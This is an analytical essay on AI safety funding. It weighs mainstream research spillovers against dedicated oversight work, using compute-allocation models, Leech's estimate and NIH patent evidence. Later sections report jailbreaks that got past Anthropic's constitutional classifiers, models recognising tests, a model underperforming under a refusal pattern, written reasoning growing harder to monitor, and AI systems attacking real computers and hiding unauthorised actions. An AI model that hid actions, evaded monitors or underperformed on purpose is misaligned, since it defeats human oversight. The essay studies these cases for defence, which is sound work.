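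Computing is easier to buy than expertise. Resolution intends to spend heavily on computing, partly so that AI systems can do some of the theoretical work on alignment. If this succeeds, a research group could use money to produce results without first finding more senior researchers. Each dollar would then become more valuable again, which would strengthen the case against spending it on fracture detectors.

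### Safety spending beside capability spending

A common argument that money is still scarce is that safety budgets are tiny next to what companies spend on making AI more capable. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, triple the amount for 2025, according to Epoch AI. Coefficient Giving's expected $1 billion is 2% of that. The comparison is inexact because OpenAI's $50 billion also pays for serving customers and some safety research, while Coefficient's money pays for much besides computing.

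A donor also can't use the ratio to work out what an extra dollar of safety research would achieve. The comparison matters more if safety researchers need similar resources to keep up. Resolution believes they do, because companies can build new systems faster than academics and small nonprofits can work out how to make them safe.

Safety research inside the companies competes with their other uses of computing. Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, asks in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* whether extra computing for safety should be taken from serving customers or from capability research. In Gan's model, a company starts with 50% of its computing in capability research, 5% in safety research and 45% serving customers. Over 18 months, its AI goes from automating programming to outperforming top human experts. A regulator tries to reduce the danger while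 limiting how much service customers lose and how long any advance is delayed.

The danger is a permanent loss of human control over AI. Gan sets its probability at 75% if nothing changes, a figure borrowed from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. The model therefore can't tell anyone how likely the loss of control is. It also assumes that safety research works, with diminishing returns. If *s* is the percentage of computing that goes to safety, researchers learn at

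½ + ½√(*s*/5)

times the starting rate. Half of the learning needs no dedicated computing, for example because it comes from studying models already in use. Tripling the safety share to 15% makes learning only 37% faster.

Taking computing from capability research for safety work removes about 25% more danger than taking the same amount from customers. It slows AI progress, which gives safety knowledge longer to build up before each advance, whereas taking computing from customers leaves the schedule unchanged. But slower progress also makes customers wait longer for better models, and for the computing that becomes free when capability research is finished. If customers could use all of that freed computing, they would lose so much service from the delay that taking computing from capability research would remove only 0.062 units of danger for each unit of service lost, compared with 0.084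 for taking it from customers. If they could use none of it, the figure for capability research would rise to 0.111, making research the better source.

Gan's baseline uses the first assumption, so a larger share for safety comes at customers' expense. Raising that share from 5% to just under 15% reduces the probability of losing control from 75% to about 58%. Doing more of the safety work early reduces it to 51%. If the initial probability is 25%, the early approach reduces it to 14%.

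If a company already puts more than about 64% of its computing into capability research, however, extra safety work should come out of that research. Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026 imply that at least 73% of its spending on computing went to something other than serving paying customers, which would put it above that threshold. Gan acknowledges that the 73% includes free users and internal use, so the true research share could be below 64%. Anthropic roughly estimates, from one week in 2026, that about 6% of its research computing went to safety.

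Neither source is a charitable budget. One percentage point of OpenAI's expected spending on computing is $500 million, or half of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit in a year. A law or company decision that moved one percentage point to safety would add far more resources than the $10 million at stake between the oversight team and the fracture-detector team in the diffusion dispute, although the company would control those resources.

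### The same $10 million from two budgets

Suppose again that the fracture detector has a transfer rate of 0.1, which makes its $10 million worth $1 million of oversight research. Let *r* be the value of whatever else the money would have done, again as a share of what the money would achieve if it went to oversight research today. The loss, in millions of dollars of oversight research, is

10 × (*r* − 0.1).

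In the first case, a private fund for catastrophic risk has $10 million left and a strong oversight team waiting for funding. Here *r* is 1, and funding the detector instead loses the equivalent of $9 million of oversight research. This is the diversion critics have in mind.

In the second case, a government agency pays for the same detector from a budget restricted to medical technology. The oversight team could never have had the money, so *r* is 0. The formula gives a loss of −1, meaning a gain equivalent to $1 million of oversight research. The grant takes no money from frontier-risk research, and nearly all of it would otherwise have gone to other medical projects.

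A rich foundation with too few grantmakers is closer to the first case than it may seem, because it can still spend next year what it doesn't spend this year. If waiting a year makes the money a fifth less useful, *r* is 0.8 and the detector still costs the equivalent of $7 million of oversight research. The value of *r* would be near zero only if the foundation expected never to find a good use for the money, perhaps because decisive advances in AI will come first or because so many new donors are about to arrive.

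New donors may well be coming. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy across all causes (Stan, 2026, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*). The projection depended on Anthropic and OpenAI going public, and Anthropic has since done so (Chen, 2026, *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*). Even 2% of the $40 billion would give AI safety $800 million a year.

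But many safety donors' wealth depends on the value of AI companies. Chen asks how likely these companies are to lose about 80% of their value within two years, and one person he consulted thought the chance was, if anything, above 10%. After such a crash, money saved in 2026 would be worth more to the field, unless AI progress also slowed enough to make the research less urgent. A foundation that expects plenty of money next year could therefore regret treating this year's money as spare.

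Reviewers' time can be scarce even when cash is not. Muehlhauser's figure for a new grantmaker is $30–100 million in grants a year. At that rate, spending two weeks of a 50-week working year on the fracture detector would delay $1.2–4 million of other grants. The same delay can occur in the government case if the agency borrows alignment researchers to judge medical proposals. A private fund can avoid most of it by rejecting unrelated applications early. Project Tailwind, Coefficient Giving's 2026 call for founders of new safety organisations, automatically filters out submissions unrelated to catastrophic AI risks.

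Funders can pay for a reviewer's time more easily than they can secure political attention. In September 2026 six AI and chip companies signed a White House accord promising to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, with independent auditors checking the results. Gan notes that the accord doesn't set aside any computing for safety research. A government that has just negotiated one agreement may be slow to start on another, and foundations can't change that by approving grants faster.

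## How can the catastrophic-risk value of mainstream research be estimated?

The transfer rate of 0.1 for the fracture detector is only an assumption, as nobody seems to have measured the rate for this project or any other. Gavin Leech, then a PhD student, made one of the few attempts to estimate what mainstream research as a whole contributes. Leech used a rough model in *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* (2020) to argue that academics in neighbouring fields do useful work of at least the same order of magnitude as the small group who work on AI safety deliberately.

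### Leech's model

People who call AI safety neglected usually count only that small group. Leech's count of the group included the safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind, independent researchers, and university researchers with the same aim. He left out the rest of academic AI, which he put at 84,000 to 103,000 computer scientists.

Most of them do nothing that would help people control artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly whatever people can. Leech filtered them with four fractions:

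- *C* is the share of AI research that tries to make systems more capable.
- *S* is the share that tries to make existing systems safe, which he called short-term safety.
- *CS* is the share of capabilities research that also helps with short-term safety. Robustness is his example, since a system that breaks when its input is noisy is both less safe and less useful.
- *SL* is the share of short-term safety research that also helps with long-term safety, meaning the control of AGI.

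The relevant share of academic AI is then

*C* × *CS* × *SL* + *S* × *SL*.

The left-hand term covers capabilities research that happens to help with safety, and the right-hand term covers research on short-term safety itself. Leech assumed that a unit of relevant academic work is 80% less effective than a unit of dedicated work. He deliberately set this discount very high to get a lower bound. For the same reason, he left out industry, every discipline except AI, and the advantages of universities, such as senior researchers who can train others.

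This example uses illustrative inputs, not Leech's own: 90,000 researchers, with *C* at 0.8, *S* at 0.05, and *CS* and *SL* both at 0.1. The relevant share is 0.008 + 0.005 = 0.013, or 1,170 researchers. After the discount, they are equivalent to 234 dedicated researchers.

The dedicated field was smaller than that in 2020. Leech found 94 people who had posted on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical safety research, since late 2018. To his knowledge, 37 of them worked on safety full-time. Larks's review of the 2019 literature covered about 110 researchers. With these inputs, mainstream research contributes at least twice as much as the dedicated field.

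If *SL* is 0.01 and everything else stays the same, the number of relevant researchers falls to 117, equivalent to about 23 dedicated ones, and the mainstream contributes much less than the dedicated field. *SL* multiplies both terms, so any error in it changes the answer proportionally. Assuming the dedicated field has 110 researchers, the two sides contribute equally when *SL* is about 0.047. In this model, Leech's conclusion therefore holds if one short-term safety project in ten helps with AGI but not if only one in a hundred does, and neither figure is based on a measurement.

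*SL* would be hard to measure, partly because it depends on what counts as short-term safety. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* counts about 30,000 articles on AI safety from 2017 to 2022, including clusters on algorithmic fairness, gender bias and data poisoning. Such a broad definition makes *S* larger but presumably makes *SL* smaller, because few people expect research on gender bias to help control AGI. Combining *S* from a broad count with *SL* from a narrow one would therefore give an answer that is too high.

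The estimate also depends on what counts as helping. Leech's stricter hypothesis is that some work on current systems will transfer directly to aligning AGI. His looser one includes indirect help, such as a paper persuading sceptical specialists that there is a control problem at all. He also acknowledged that short-term and long-term safety might be separate classes of problem, in which case *SL* would be close to zero and the calculation would be a mistake.

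He later judged that "the numbers are wrong and the argument is sound". That seems about right if the argument is only that mainstream research's contribution could be large, but the model can't show that it is.

### What the commenters disputed

Several people who replied to Leech's post accepted its structure but disagreed about the discount. One commenter, Buck, gave Leech about a 30% chance of being roughly right. He thought the dedicated field had done something like 70% of the work, weighted by value, because the core problems probably need focused attention and people with other goals will rarely solve them.

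Buck's figure implies a much larger discount. If 110 dedicated researchers did 70% of the valuable work, everyone else did as much as 47 dedicated researchers would have. Averaged over the 1,170 relevant academics in the example, each did 4% as much valuable work as a dedicated researcher, a discount of 96%.

The 70% figure is also a guess, but Buck had some evidence from the post itself, where Leech had listed nine useful contributions from academia over about two decades. One was inverse reinforcement learning, which means inferring what someone wants from how they behave. Leech thought that two pieces of dedicated work from 2019 were each more significant than anything on the list. Buck replied that this fitted badly with the claim that the two groups were about equally productive. Leech answered that he had happened across the nine and hadn't searched for more. A systematic search would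 be better evidence than either man's impression, although someone would still have to judge which contributions mattered.

Another commenter, Vojta, asked how much less useful research becomes when the researcher has never heard of the risk. He thought the loss might be only 10%, but wouldn't have been too surprised by 98%. The table applies his range to the same 90,000 researchers.

| Discount on mainstream work | Worth in dedicated researchers if *SL* is 0.1 | Worth if *SL* is 0.01 |
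|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,053 | 105 |
| 80% (Leech) | 234 | 23 |
| 98% | 23 | 2 |

Vojta concluded that if the researcher's aim matters a lot, funders could gain a great deal by getting academics to work on catastrophic risk itself. This conclusion is more reliable than any of the numerical estimates. It favours programmes like the one at Schmidt Sciences, where applicants have to argue that their work would reduce frontier risks, over grants for work a laboratory was already doing.

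Ben Todd of 80,000 Hours objected that nearly every cause has large neighbouring fields, so counting them makes every cause look better funded and may leave their ranking unchanged. Another commenter gave the example of animal welfare, which nobody would call well funded just because thousands of academics study animals. This is a good objection when someone is choosing between AI safety and another cause. It matters less to a funder who has $10 million for AI safety and is choosing between two applications, because that funder needs to know how much the fracture detector helps, which doesn't depend on other causes.

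Adding up researchers across areas of safety is also a problem because, as one commenter noted, only some areas can substitute for each other. If a safe system must be both aligned and robust, a thousand extra robustness researchers can't make up for a lack of progress on alignment. Leech agreed that direct work was still necessary.

### How often research on one problem helps with another

Other sciences have better records of how research is eventually used. Medicine is especially useful because the 27 institutes and centres of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) are typically organised around diseases or parts of the body. Most grants therefore have a target disease, and economists can check whether the benefits were for that disease.

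*Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2019) compared later patenting by companies across research areas that had received larger and smaller funding windfalls. Each NIH institute funds applications in order of their scores until its money runs out. Applications just above and just below the cutoff are probably about equally good, so an area that happens to have more of them just above it gets a windfall that has little to do with its promise.

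Azoulay and colleagues found that an extra $10 million for a research area led to about 2.7 more patents. When they separated the patents by disease, they estimated 1.4 more for the disease the grant was for and 2.2 more for others. These two estimates add up to more than 2.7 and have standard errors of about 0.9 and 1.1, so the exact split is unreliable. But a large part of the benefit, probably at least half, went to diseases the money wasn't meant for. Their explanation is that many diseases share the same underlying biology. For example, a cancer institute might pay for a study of cell division in frog embryos that later helps people who study ageing.

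Research on energy supports the same conclusion. In *Estimating Spillovers from Publicly Funded R&D*, Myers and Lanahan (2022) studied US Department of Energy grants to small firms and estimated that for every patent by a recipient, other inventors produced three more. Many of these were in technical areas far from those the department had targeted. According to Clancy, in *Government Funding for R&D and Productivity Growth*, unanticipated beneficiaries of research often gain more than the intended target.

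A government can count benefits wherever they occur, but a donor who wants to prevent an AI catastrophe cares only about benefits to that goal, so these spillovers support diffusion less strongly for the donor. If the 2.2 patents in other diseases were spread evenly over the NIH's 26 other institutes and centres, each would get about 0.085 patents, compared with 1.4 for the disease that the grant targeted. The transfer rate from one disease to any particular other disease would then be about 0.06. In reality, closely related diseases must gain more than this and distant ones less, so the rate for AI research depends on how closely a fracture detector's errors resemble misalignment.

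In the energy data, the estimated cost of a patent also depends on how narrowly the goal is defined. An analysis for the US National Academies, which used work by Myers and Lanahan, found that this cost could be three to four times higher if only inventions that strictly matched a grant's objectives were counted.

A patent is also a much weaker result than a solution to a named problem. Companies patent all sorts of things, and they cite scientific articles partly for legal reasons, so a citation doesn't prove that the inventor needed the article. Azoulay and colleagues found that $10 million led to only 0.054 more patents associated with approved drugs, or about one for every fifty patents overall. An approved drug has about eight patents on average. If all eight contribute equally, the NIH must spend about $1.5 billion to get one more drug. (Patents also miss some benefits, such as research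 that changes how doctors treat patients without any new product.)

The result can change greatly depending on which link between grants and patents is counted. *Taking Stock*, Sampat's review of research on the NIH, reports that 8% of NIH grants led directly to a patent, while 31% produced an article that a company's patent cited. Sampat, who worked on both patent studies described here, says citation links still need more validation.

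A later project by some of the same economists has an even wider gap. They identified the 40% of NIH grants with the worst review scores and looked for links to drugs approved since 2000. MIT News' *How federal research support has helped create life changing medicines* reports that more than half of the drugs are "connected" to such research. Clancy's *What if the NIH had been 40% smaller?* explains that more than half of the drugs have a patent that cites at least one article from these grants, but only 14 have a patent that directly acknowledges the grants' support. A similar exercise for AI could easily find that most papers on scalable oversight cite some robustness research, but that would be weak evidence that the oversight researchers had needed it.

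Researchers can also start from a success and trace the research that led to it. In 1976 Julius Comroe and Robert Dripps reported that 41% of the articles essential to later clinical advances had no clinical aim, and that 62% came from basic research. Grant, Green and Mason (2010), in *From bedside to bench*, tried to repeat this for neonatal intensive care and concluded that the original study was neither repeatable nor reliable. Using a different method, they found that only 2–21% of the research behind five major advances was basic, but they warned against reading too much into their own figures.

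Comroe and Dripps's 41% is the share of essential articles that came from research with another aim. Even if they were right, it would not estimate *SL*, which is the share of research with another aim that turns out to help. Suppose an advance depends on 100 articles, 41 of which had no clinical aim, and scientists published 100,000 articles with no clinical aim. The chance that a given one of those 100,000 was essential is then about 0.04%. A funder deciding whether to support the fracture detector needs this kind of probability, which in the example is far smaller than 41%.

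The value of research also depends on when it becomes useful. Grant and colleagues looked at advances in newborn care that came about 17 years after the research behind them. Ideas probably move faster in AI, but a donor who expects dangerous systems within a few years should still give little credit to research that might prove useful in the 2040s. Leech said that his conclusions were extremely sensitive to when AGI arrives.

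### Average value and the next dollar

Even if Leech is right about the total, the classifier could still be a poor choice for the next $10 million. In the example with *SL* at 0.1, the mainstream's 90,000 people contribute as much as 234 dedicated researchers. An average short-term safety researcher contributes 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 times as much as a dedicated one. If both cost the same to employ, $10 million spent on average short-term safety projects does as much to prevent a catastrophe as $200,000 spent on oversight.

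But a funder doesn't have to pick projects at random. A project that definitely helps with AGI is worth 0.2 under Leech's discount, ten times the average, and a good judge might find some worth more. Most of the value of mainstream research to a frontier-risk donor may therefore come from choosing well, which takes time from grantmakers, who are already scarce.

These figures are averages over existing research. The next dollar could achieve less, because the best researchers and ideas may already have funding. The economist Popp found no sign that larger energy research budgets reduced publications per dollar, but did find some evidence that the additional papers were of lower quality, judging by citations.

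The medical evidence is a little more encouraging. Azoulay and colleagues based their estimate on grants near the funding cutoff, so an additional $10 million would produce roughly 2.7 patents. Among applications close to the cutoff, they found no clear relationship between a grant's rank and its results. Other work they cite found that better scores do predict better results across all funded grants. An additional grant is therefore probably less productive than the best existing ones, but it still has some value.

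A commenter on Leech's post gave a reason to expect a steeper fall in AI. General progress in a field at first helps with many specific problems by providing theory, tools and good habits. As the field grows, it splits into branches, and researchers concentrate on the ones that interest them. If aligning AGI isn't one of these, mainstream research will eventually have contributed most of what it can, and people will need to work on the rest of the problem directly. The commenter thought that past AI research had contributed significantly to alignment, but that the value of such research would decline unless the field took up the subject.

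The opposite is also possible, because returns to dedicated research diminish too. Suppose that mainstream research costs $1 billion a year, dedicated research costs $50 million, and each reduces the risk of catastrophe by the same amount. The average mainstream dollar then does one-twentieth as much as the average dedicated dollar. If returns diminish at the same rate in both fields, the next mainstream dollar also does one-twentieth as much as the next dedicated dollar. The two would be equally useful only if returns to dedicated research had fallen twenty times further than returns to mainstream research. The shortages of grantmakers and senior researchers in 2026 make some decline in returns to dedicated research very likely, but a twentyfold difference would be surprising.

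The next dollar also matters less if someone else was about to spend it. In a reply to Leech, a commenter named Dan, whose job was getting AI models into hospital radiology clinics, wrote that distribution shift was such a problem that his team had to build additional models to catch unusual images and check that each scan showed the right part of the body. He thought every major company deploying machine learning had similar trouble and an enormous commercial incentive to fix it. If so, hospitals or manufacturers will probably pay for much of the work on the fracture detector eventually, with or without a grant.

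But Dan applied the same reasoning to frontier-risk research. Companies can't sell a language model that insults its users, so he expected them to spend heavily on that kind of alignment, and he complained that safety donors were funding too much of it. He made an exception for mechanistic interpretability, which he considered very neglected. The oversight team's proposal would need the same scrutiny, since AI companies also need ways to check work that their staff can't easily judge.

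## Which mainstream methods have helped with frontier AI?

Leech had to guess how much ordinary safety research would carry over to the most capable systems. There is now evidence for particular methods. Some ideas that began in work on image classifiers are now used in the safeguards of frontier models, while other methods have had no comparable use. Much of the best evidence comes from Anthropic, which tested its own models and has an interest in the results.

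### Average performance and worst cases

The main reason to expect mainstream methods to transfer badly is that they are designed to improve average performance, while preventing a catastrophe requires limiting the worst thing a system might do, even if it would do it only once in millions of uses. People who build fracture detectors, for example, work on average performance because a hospital can accept a tool that misses the occasional fracture, provided it misses fewer than the one before.

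Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, draws two contrasts between mainstream and alignment research. Mainstream researchers usually show that a system can do something, whereas alignment researchers have to show that it won't do something, even under pressure. Mainstream researchers also report averages, whereas alignment researchers need to limit *fat-tailed* losses, in which a few rare events account for most of the harm. A team can meet one demand and miss the other, for instance by searching for dangerous behaviour but reporting only the average success rate of its attacks.

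Suppose a model has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster each time it carries out a task. It would look perfect on any ordinary benchmark. Over a million independent tasks, the chance of at least one disaster would be

1 − 0.999999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

A tester would need about three million trials without a failure to be 95% confident that the true failure rate was below one in a million. This assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. If it can recognise tests, even three million passes are weak evidence. Navaie adds that a pass may itself be evidence of deception. That seems too strong on its own, since a safe model would also pass.

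Mainstream researchers can fairly reply that some of them have studied worst cases for years. Work on adversarial robustness starts from the most damaging input an attacker can find. Safety engineers think similarly. Navaie cites aviation's target of less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, and nuclear regulators' demands for redundancy and explicit analysis of uncertainty. Navaie wants alignment researchers to learn from these fields but not to copy the aviation number, because nobody has the AI accident statistics needed to make such a number meaningful.

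Alignment researchers don't always report worst cases either. In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, Navaie found that four reported worst-case or adversarial results. None of the ten cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attack on its central claim. Navaie coded the papers alone, and the sample is so small that the true share reporting such results could be anywhere from about 17% to 69%. Still, the finding makes it hard to separate the two fields by whether they study average or worst cases.

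Engineers seldom have to test a machine that behaves differently during an inspection. Volkswagen's diesel cars did, but only because people programmed them to. For a donor worried about misalignment, the most valuable mainstream methods would be those that still work when the system itself conceals its failures.

### Adversarial robustness

The original problem concerned images. An attacker changes a picture so slightly that a person would notice nothing, and the classifier changes its answer. For a scan *x* with the correct label *y*, the attacker looks for the alteration *δ* that gives

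max *L*(*f*(*x* + *δ*), *y*), subject to ‖*δ*‖ ≤ *ε*,

where *f* is the classifier, *L* measures its error and *ε* is the largest change allowed. One standard defence, adversarial training, generates such altered images during training and teaches the classifier to label them correctly. Researchers can then measure how many images it still gets right under the worst alteration they can find.

Language models have no obvious *ε*, the limit on how much an attacker may alter an input. An attacker may write anything, and someone has to judge whether the answer was harmful. *Position* (2025), a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that this has made the field's problems less clearly defined, harder to solve and harder to evaluate than the old ones, which researchers had already worked on for a decade. If that is right, a grant for making image classifiers resist small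 alterations is unlikely to help much with chatbots.

Developers have made some progress by leaving the language model as it is and training a separate classifier to watch the conversation and stop it if necessary. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a version for Claude 3.5 Sonnet that focuses on questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Through a bug-bounty programme, outsiders spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417) trying to find a *universal jailbreak*, a single strategy that works on most questions in a subject. The defence was expensive to run, adding 23% to computing costs, and it refused 0.38% of ordinary traffic.

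Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) attacked that design further in *Constitutional Classifiers++* and found that people could get past it by disguising a request or an answer. The design's classifiers judged questions and answers separately, so the team at Anthropic replaced them with one that reads each answer together with the question. They then paid people to attack both designs. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of eight target questions, with each answer at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

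Attackers found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the old design and two in 226,000 queries to the new one. That is about half the rate per query, but the numbers are small. If the two designs had been equally vulnerable, attackers would still have found two or fewer in the new one about a quarter of the time. The systems also guarded different models, which Cunningham and colleagues think made little difference. A second version of the new design, which uses less compute, had almost the same rate as the first version (five in 569,000), which makes the improvement somewhat more believable.

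The final system refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic in a trial that ran alongside the live service. It used less than a fortieth of the computing power that the first version of the new design needed. In more than 1,700 hours of attempts, nobody found an attack that got answers to all eight questions in as much detail as an unguarded model would give.

Even a successful attack may be less useful than it looks, because disguising a question can make the model worse at answering it. Cunningham and colleagues tried two such attacks on Claude Opus 4, using hard science questions. Its accuracy fell from 74% to 49% with one and to 32% with the other. They conclude from the gap between the two attacks that a cleverer attacker could probably find a disguise that reduces accuracy less.

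These experiments draw more on the practices of robustness research than on its algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues cite earlier work on adversarial examples as evidence that attackers usually find a way around a defence that once worked, so they had people attack each version afresh rather than relying on a fixed list of old jailbreaks. This practice is valuable, but another grant for image robustness wouldn't necessarily improve it.

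The classifiers also have limits. Experts working outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the cheaper intermediate version, though this took a lot of effort and automated tools. The classifiers are also meant to stop people from misusing a model, so they give little protection against a misaligned model that causes harm in a way they weren't trained to recognise.

### Interpretability

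The final system is so cheap largely because of an old interpretability technique, the *linear probe*. As a language model writes, it produces long lists of numbers that represent its internal activity. A probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

*p* = *σ*(*w* · *h* + *b*).

Here *h* is the list of numbers, *w* the weights, *b* a constant and *σ* a function that maps any total to the range from 0 to 1. The model has already computed *h*, so the probe adds almost no computation. The earliest work that Cunningham and colleagues cite on such probes is from 2016, two years before OpenAI's first GPT model.

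They had to adapt it because their training data was labeled only by whether a whole conversation was harmful, while the probe had to classify the text as each word appeared, and one odd word could trigger it. So they averaged the totals over a sliding window. With a window of four words, totals of 6, −2, −2 and −2 average to 0, so the single alarming word no longer stops the answer. On a fixed collection of past jailbreaks, probes did about as well as small separate classifiers, and a combination of the two did better than either.

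A probe can only find what somebody has trained it to find. Mechanistic interpretability is more ambitious and tries to explain why a model did something. In one experiment in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered all 129 questions, each with two possible answers. When the researchers added a sentence suggesting that the user would do harm with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about what guessing would give.

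The researchers traced the change to a pattern of internal activity associated with refusing, which reduced how much the model drew on the correct option. When they suppressed that one pattern, accuracy rose to 93%. Safety researchers worry a great deal about models that perform worse than they could, and this is a small example. But the team presented it as an early result, the kind one might share at a lab meeting, and the mechanism looks more like refusal behavior carrying over into a multiple-choice test than a plan to deceive.

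*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that translates a model's internal activity into ordinary sentences. The method trains two copies of a model together. One turns a list of internal numbers into a description, and the other tries to rebuild the numbers from the description alone. If the rebuilt numbers are close to the originals, the description must have carried a lot of information.

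Anthropic used this method to check Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases where the model's internal activity indicated that it was in a test, although the model didn't mention one in its written answer. Ordinary behavioural tests can't provide this sort of evidence. However, the training rewards accurate rebuilding and doesn't directly reward true descriptions, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings by other means.

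In December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team announced that it now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). It had mainly tried to work out the complete mechanisms of neural networks by breaking them into understandable parts. One reason for the change is that reading what a model writes is becoming a less reliable way to catch problems. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

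The other reason is that investigators now have real incidents to study. AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Investigators want to know what was happening inside the model at the time. Tools that translate internal activity into text already support some of the monitors Anthropic runs in production, but Lindsey says these tools aren't reliable enough to be the main defence.

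Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. Neel Nanda and colleagues described it in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) as a move from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that bear directly on whether AGI goes well. Two leading teams have therefore turned away from the most ambitious part of a frontier-risk agenda, while the simple probe has proved useful. This gives some support to a broad portfolio. But frontier-risk researchers adapted the probe themselves, and they also invented the method of translating activity into text. None of these results used the heat maps that might help a radiologist read a scan.

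### Uncertainty and unfamiliar inputs

If a fracture detector accurately estimates how likely each of its readings is to be right, a hospital can send the doubtful scans to a radiologist. Researchers call a system *calibrated* if, for example, it is right about 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence. Related methods flag inputs that are very different from the training data, like the unusual scans that Dan's radiology team had to catch.

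Language models complicate this because they can express one answer in many ways. In a 2024 experiment in *Nature*, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues asked a model the same question several times, grouped answers with the same meaning, and measured how widely the answers spread across the groups. If the groups have shares *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, the spread, or *semantic entropy*, is

*H* = −Σ *pᵢ* ln *pᵢ*.

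Ten answers that all mean the same thing give an *H* of 0. If seven share one meaning and the other three share another, *H* is 0.61, and the user has more reason to doubt the reply. Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, *H* separated right from wrong answers with an average score of 0.79, where guessing would score 0.5. The same calculation without grouping answers by meaning scored 0.69.

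This helps anyone who relies on a chatbot for facts, although the models in the experiment were much weaker than those of 2026. It also illustrates weak transfer. Farquhar and colleagues aimed to catch answers that a model makes up more or less at random. They explicitly excluded cases where a model is consistently wrong, or gives false answers because training rewarded it for doing so. A misaligned model could give the same false answer every time, and its semantic entropy would then be zero.

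Methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs have a similar weakness. They could warn an operator when a model enters a situation unlike its training, which helps against ordinary mistakes. But if the model is misaligned, the warning has to come from a separate monitor that the model can't influence.

Anthropic's classifiers do something similar to passing on doubtful cases. In the cheaper version of the new design, a small classifier checks every exchange and sends roughly 10% of them to a larger, more accurate one. This change, along with newer models and better engineering, reduced the cost by a factor of 5.4. But the small classifier picks out exchanges that look harmful, and an unfamiliar kind of attack may look harmless.

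### Formal verification

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system has a stated property in every case its designers have described. For a controller that steers a physical machine, the proof often uses a *Lyapunov function*, which assigns each state *x* of the machine a number *V*(*x*) that is zero at the target state and positive everywhere else. If the controller always makes *V* fall, the machine moves towards the target, like a ball losing energy as it settles at the bottom of a bowl. Finding a suitable *V* can be very hard, but checking one is much easier.

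Formal verification works best on small programs and controllers with precise requirements. About a decade ago, DARPA's HACMS programme showed that engineers could use it to make software meaningfully secure. It is much less suited to large language models, because of their size and because safety is so hard to define for a chatbot.

Britain's Safeguarded AI programme was an attempt to get around this. ARIA, a government research agency, runs the programme with a budget of £59 million, according to ARIA's *Funded projects*. Under the original plan, from early 2024, a powerful AI system would work behind a "gatekeeper". People would agree on a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world and a specification of what counts as safe. The AI would then have to prove that its proposed controller met the specification. ARIA hoped to build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only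 in this way.

By 2026 the programme had changed course. Its director, Nora Ammann, says in *Safeguarded AI* that this was because AI had improved faster than expected and timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. ARIA moved £18 million, nearly a third of the budget, from training specialised AI models to building tools for modelling and proof. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with applications in cybersecurity.

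ARIA's reasons for cancelling its £18 million competition are a rare public example of a funder applying the counterfactual test. David Dalrymple, then the director, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he expected many of the planned capabilities to "come online soon by default". With applications about to close, he thought it more likely than not that he would choose none of the teams.

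Much of the programme's theory money has gone to university researchers in fields such as probability, logic and category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics. The programme chose this apparent diffusion deliberately and has stated how the work is meant to help with frontier risk. Dalrymple's leading example of an application was a provably secure firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, which AI may make easier to attack.

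The new plan relies on AI systems to write both the software and the proofs. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team*, which studies the most dangerous capabilities of the company's models, language models are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale. A small, trusted program checks each proof, and the proof's validity doesn't depend on what the AI that wrote it was trying to achieve. This is an advantage over ordinary testing, which a model could pass by recognising the test and behaving well only while it lasts.

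But a proof covers only what the specification says. As Ammann acknowledges, people have to trust the specifications and the assumptions behind them, so these need careful human review. She also thinks a direct proof may be infeasible for something like a neural network controlling a power grid. In such cases, her programme would train a second network to serve as *V* and check that instead. Nobody has a comparable plan for proving that a general-purpose chatbot won't manipulate its users.

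### Fairness and privacy

Fairness researchers usually compare outcomes between groups. A lender might require that, among people who would repay a loan, the same share is wrongly rejected in each group. This is a stricter standard than good average performance, because a program can be accurate overall and still treat a small group badly.

However, fairness methods compare groups that somebody has chosen in advance, and they measure failures that are common enough to count. A method that finds a five-point difference in rejection rates isn't suited to finding an action that a model takes once in a million tasks. No fairness method seems to have been shown to reduce catastrophic risk from a frontier model. Frontier safety research may even help fairness research instead. The descriptions that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues produced sometimes included a user's gender or occupation, inferred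 from context, which someone auditing a chatbot for bias would want to see.

The best-known privacy method, *differential privacy*, adds random noise so that nobody can tell whether one person's record was in the data. An algorithm *A* has this property at level *ε* if, for any two datasets *D* and *D*′ that differ by one record and any set of outputs *S*,

P(*A*(*D*) ∈ *S*) ≤ *e*^*ε* × P(*A*(*D*′) ∈ *S*).

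A smaller *ε* gives more privacy. The guarantee holds in the worst case, for every person and every possible output, but it limits only how much an output reveals about a single record. A model could satisfy it and still explain how to make a nerve agent if enough documents in its training data covered the subject.

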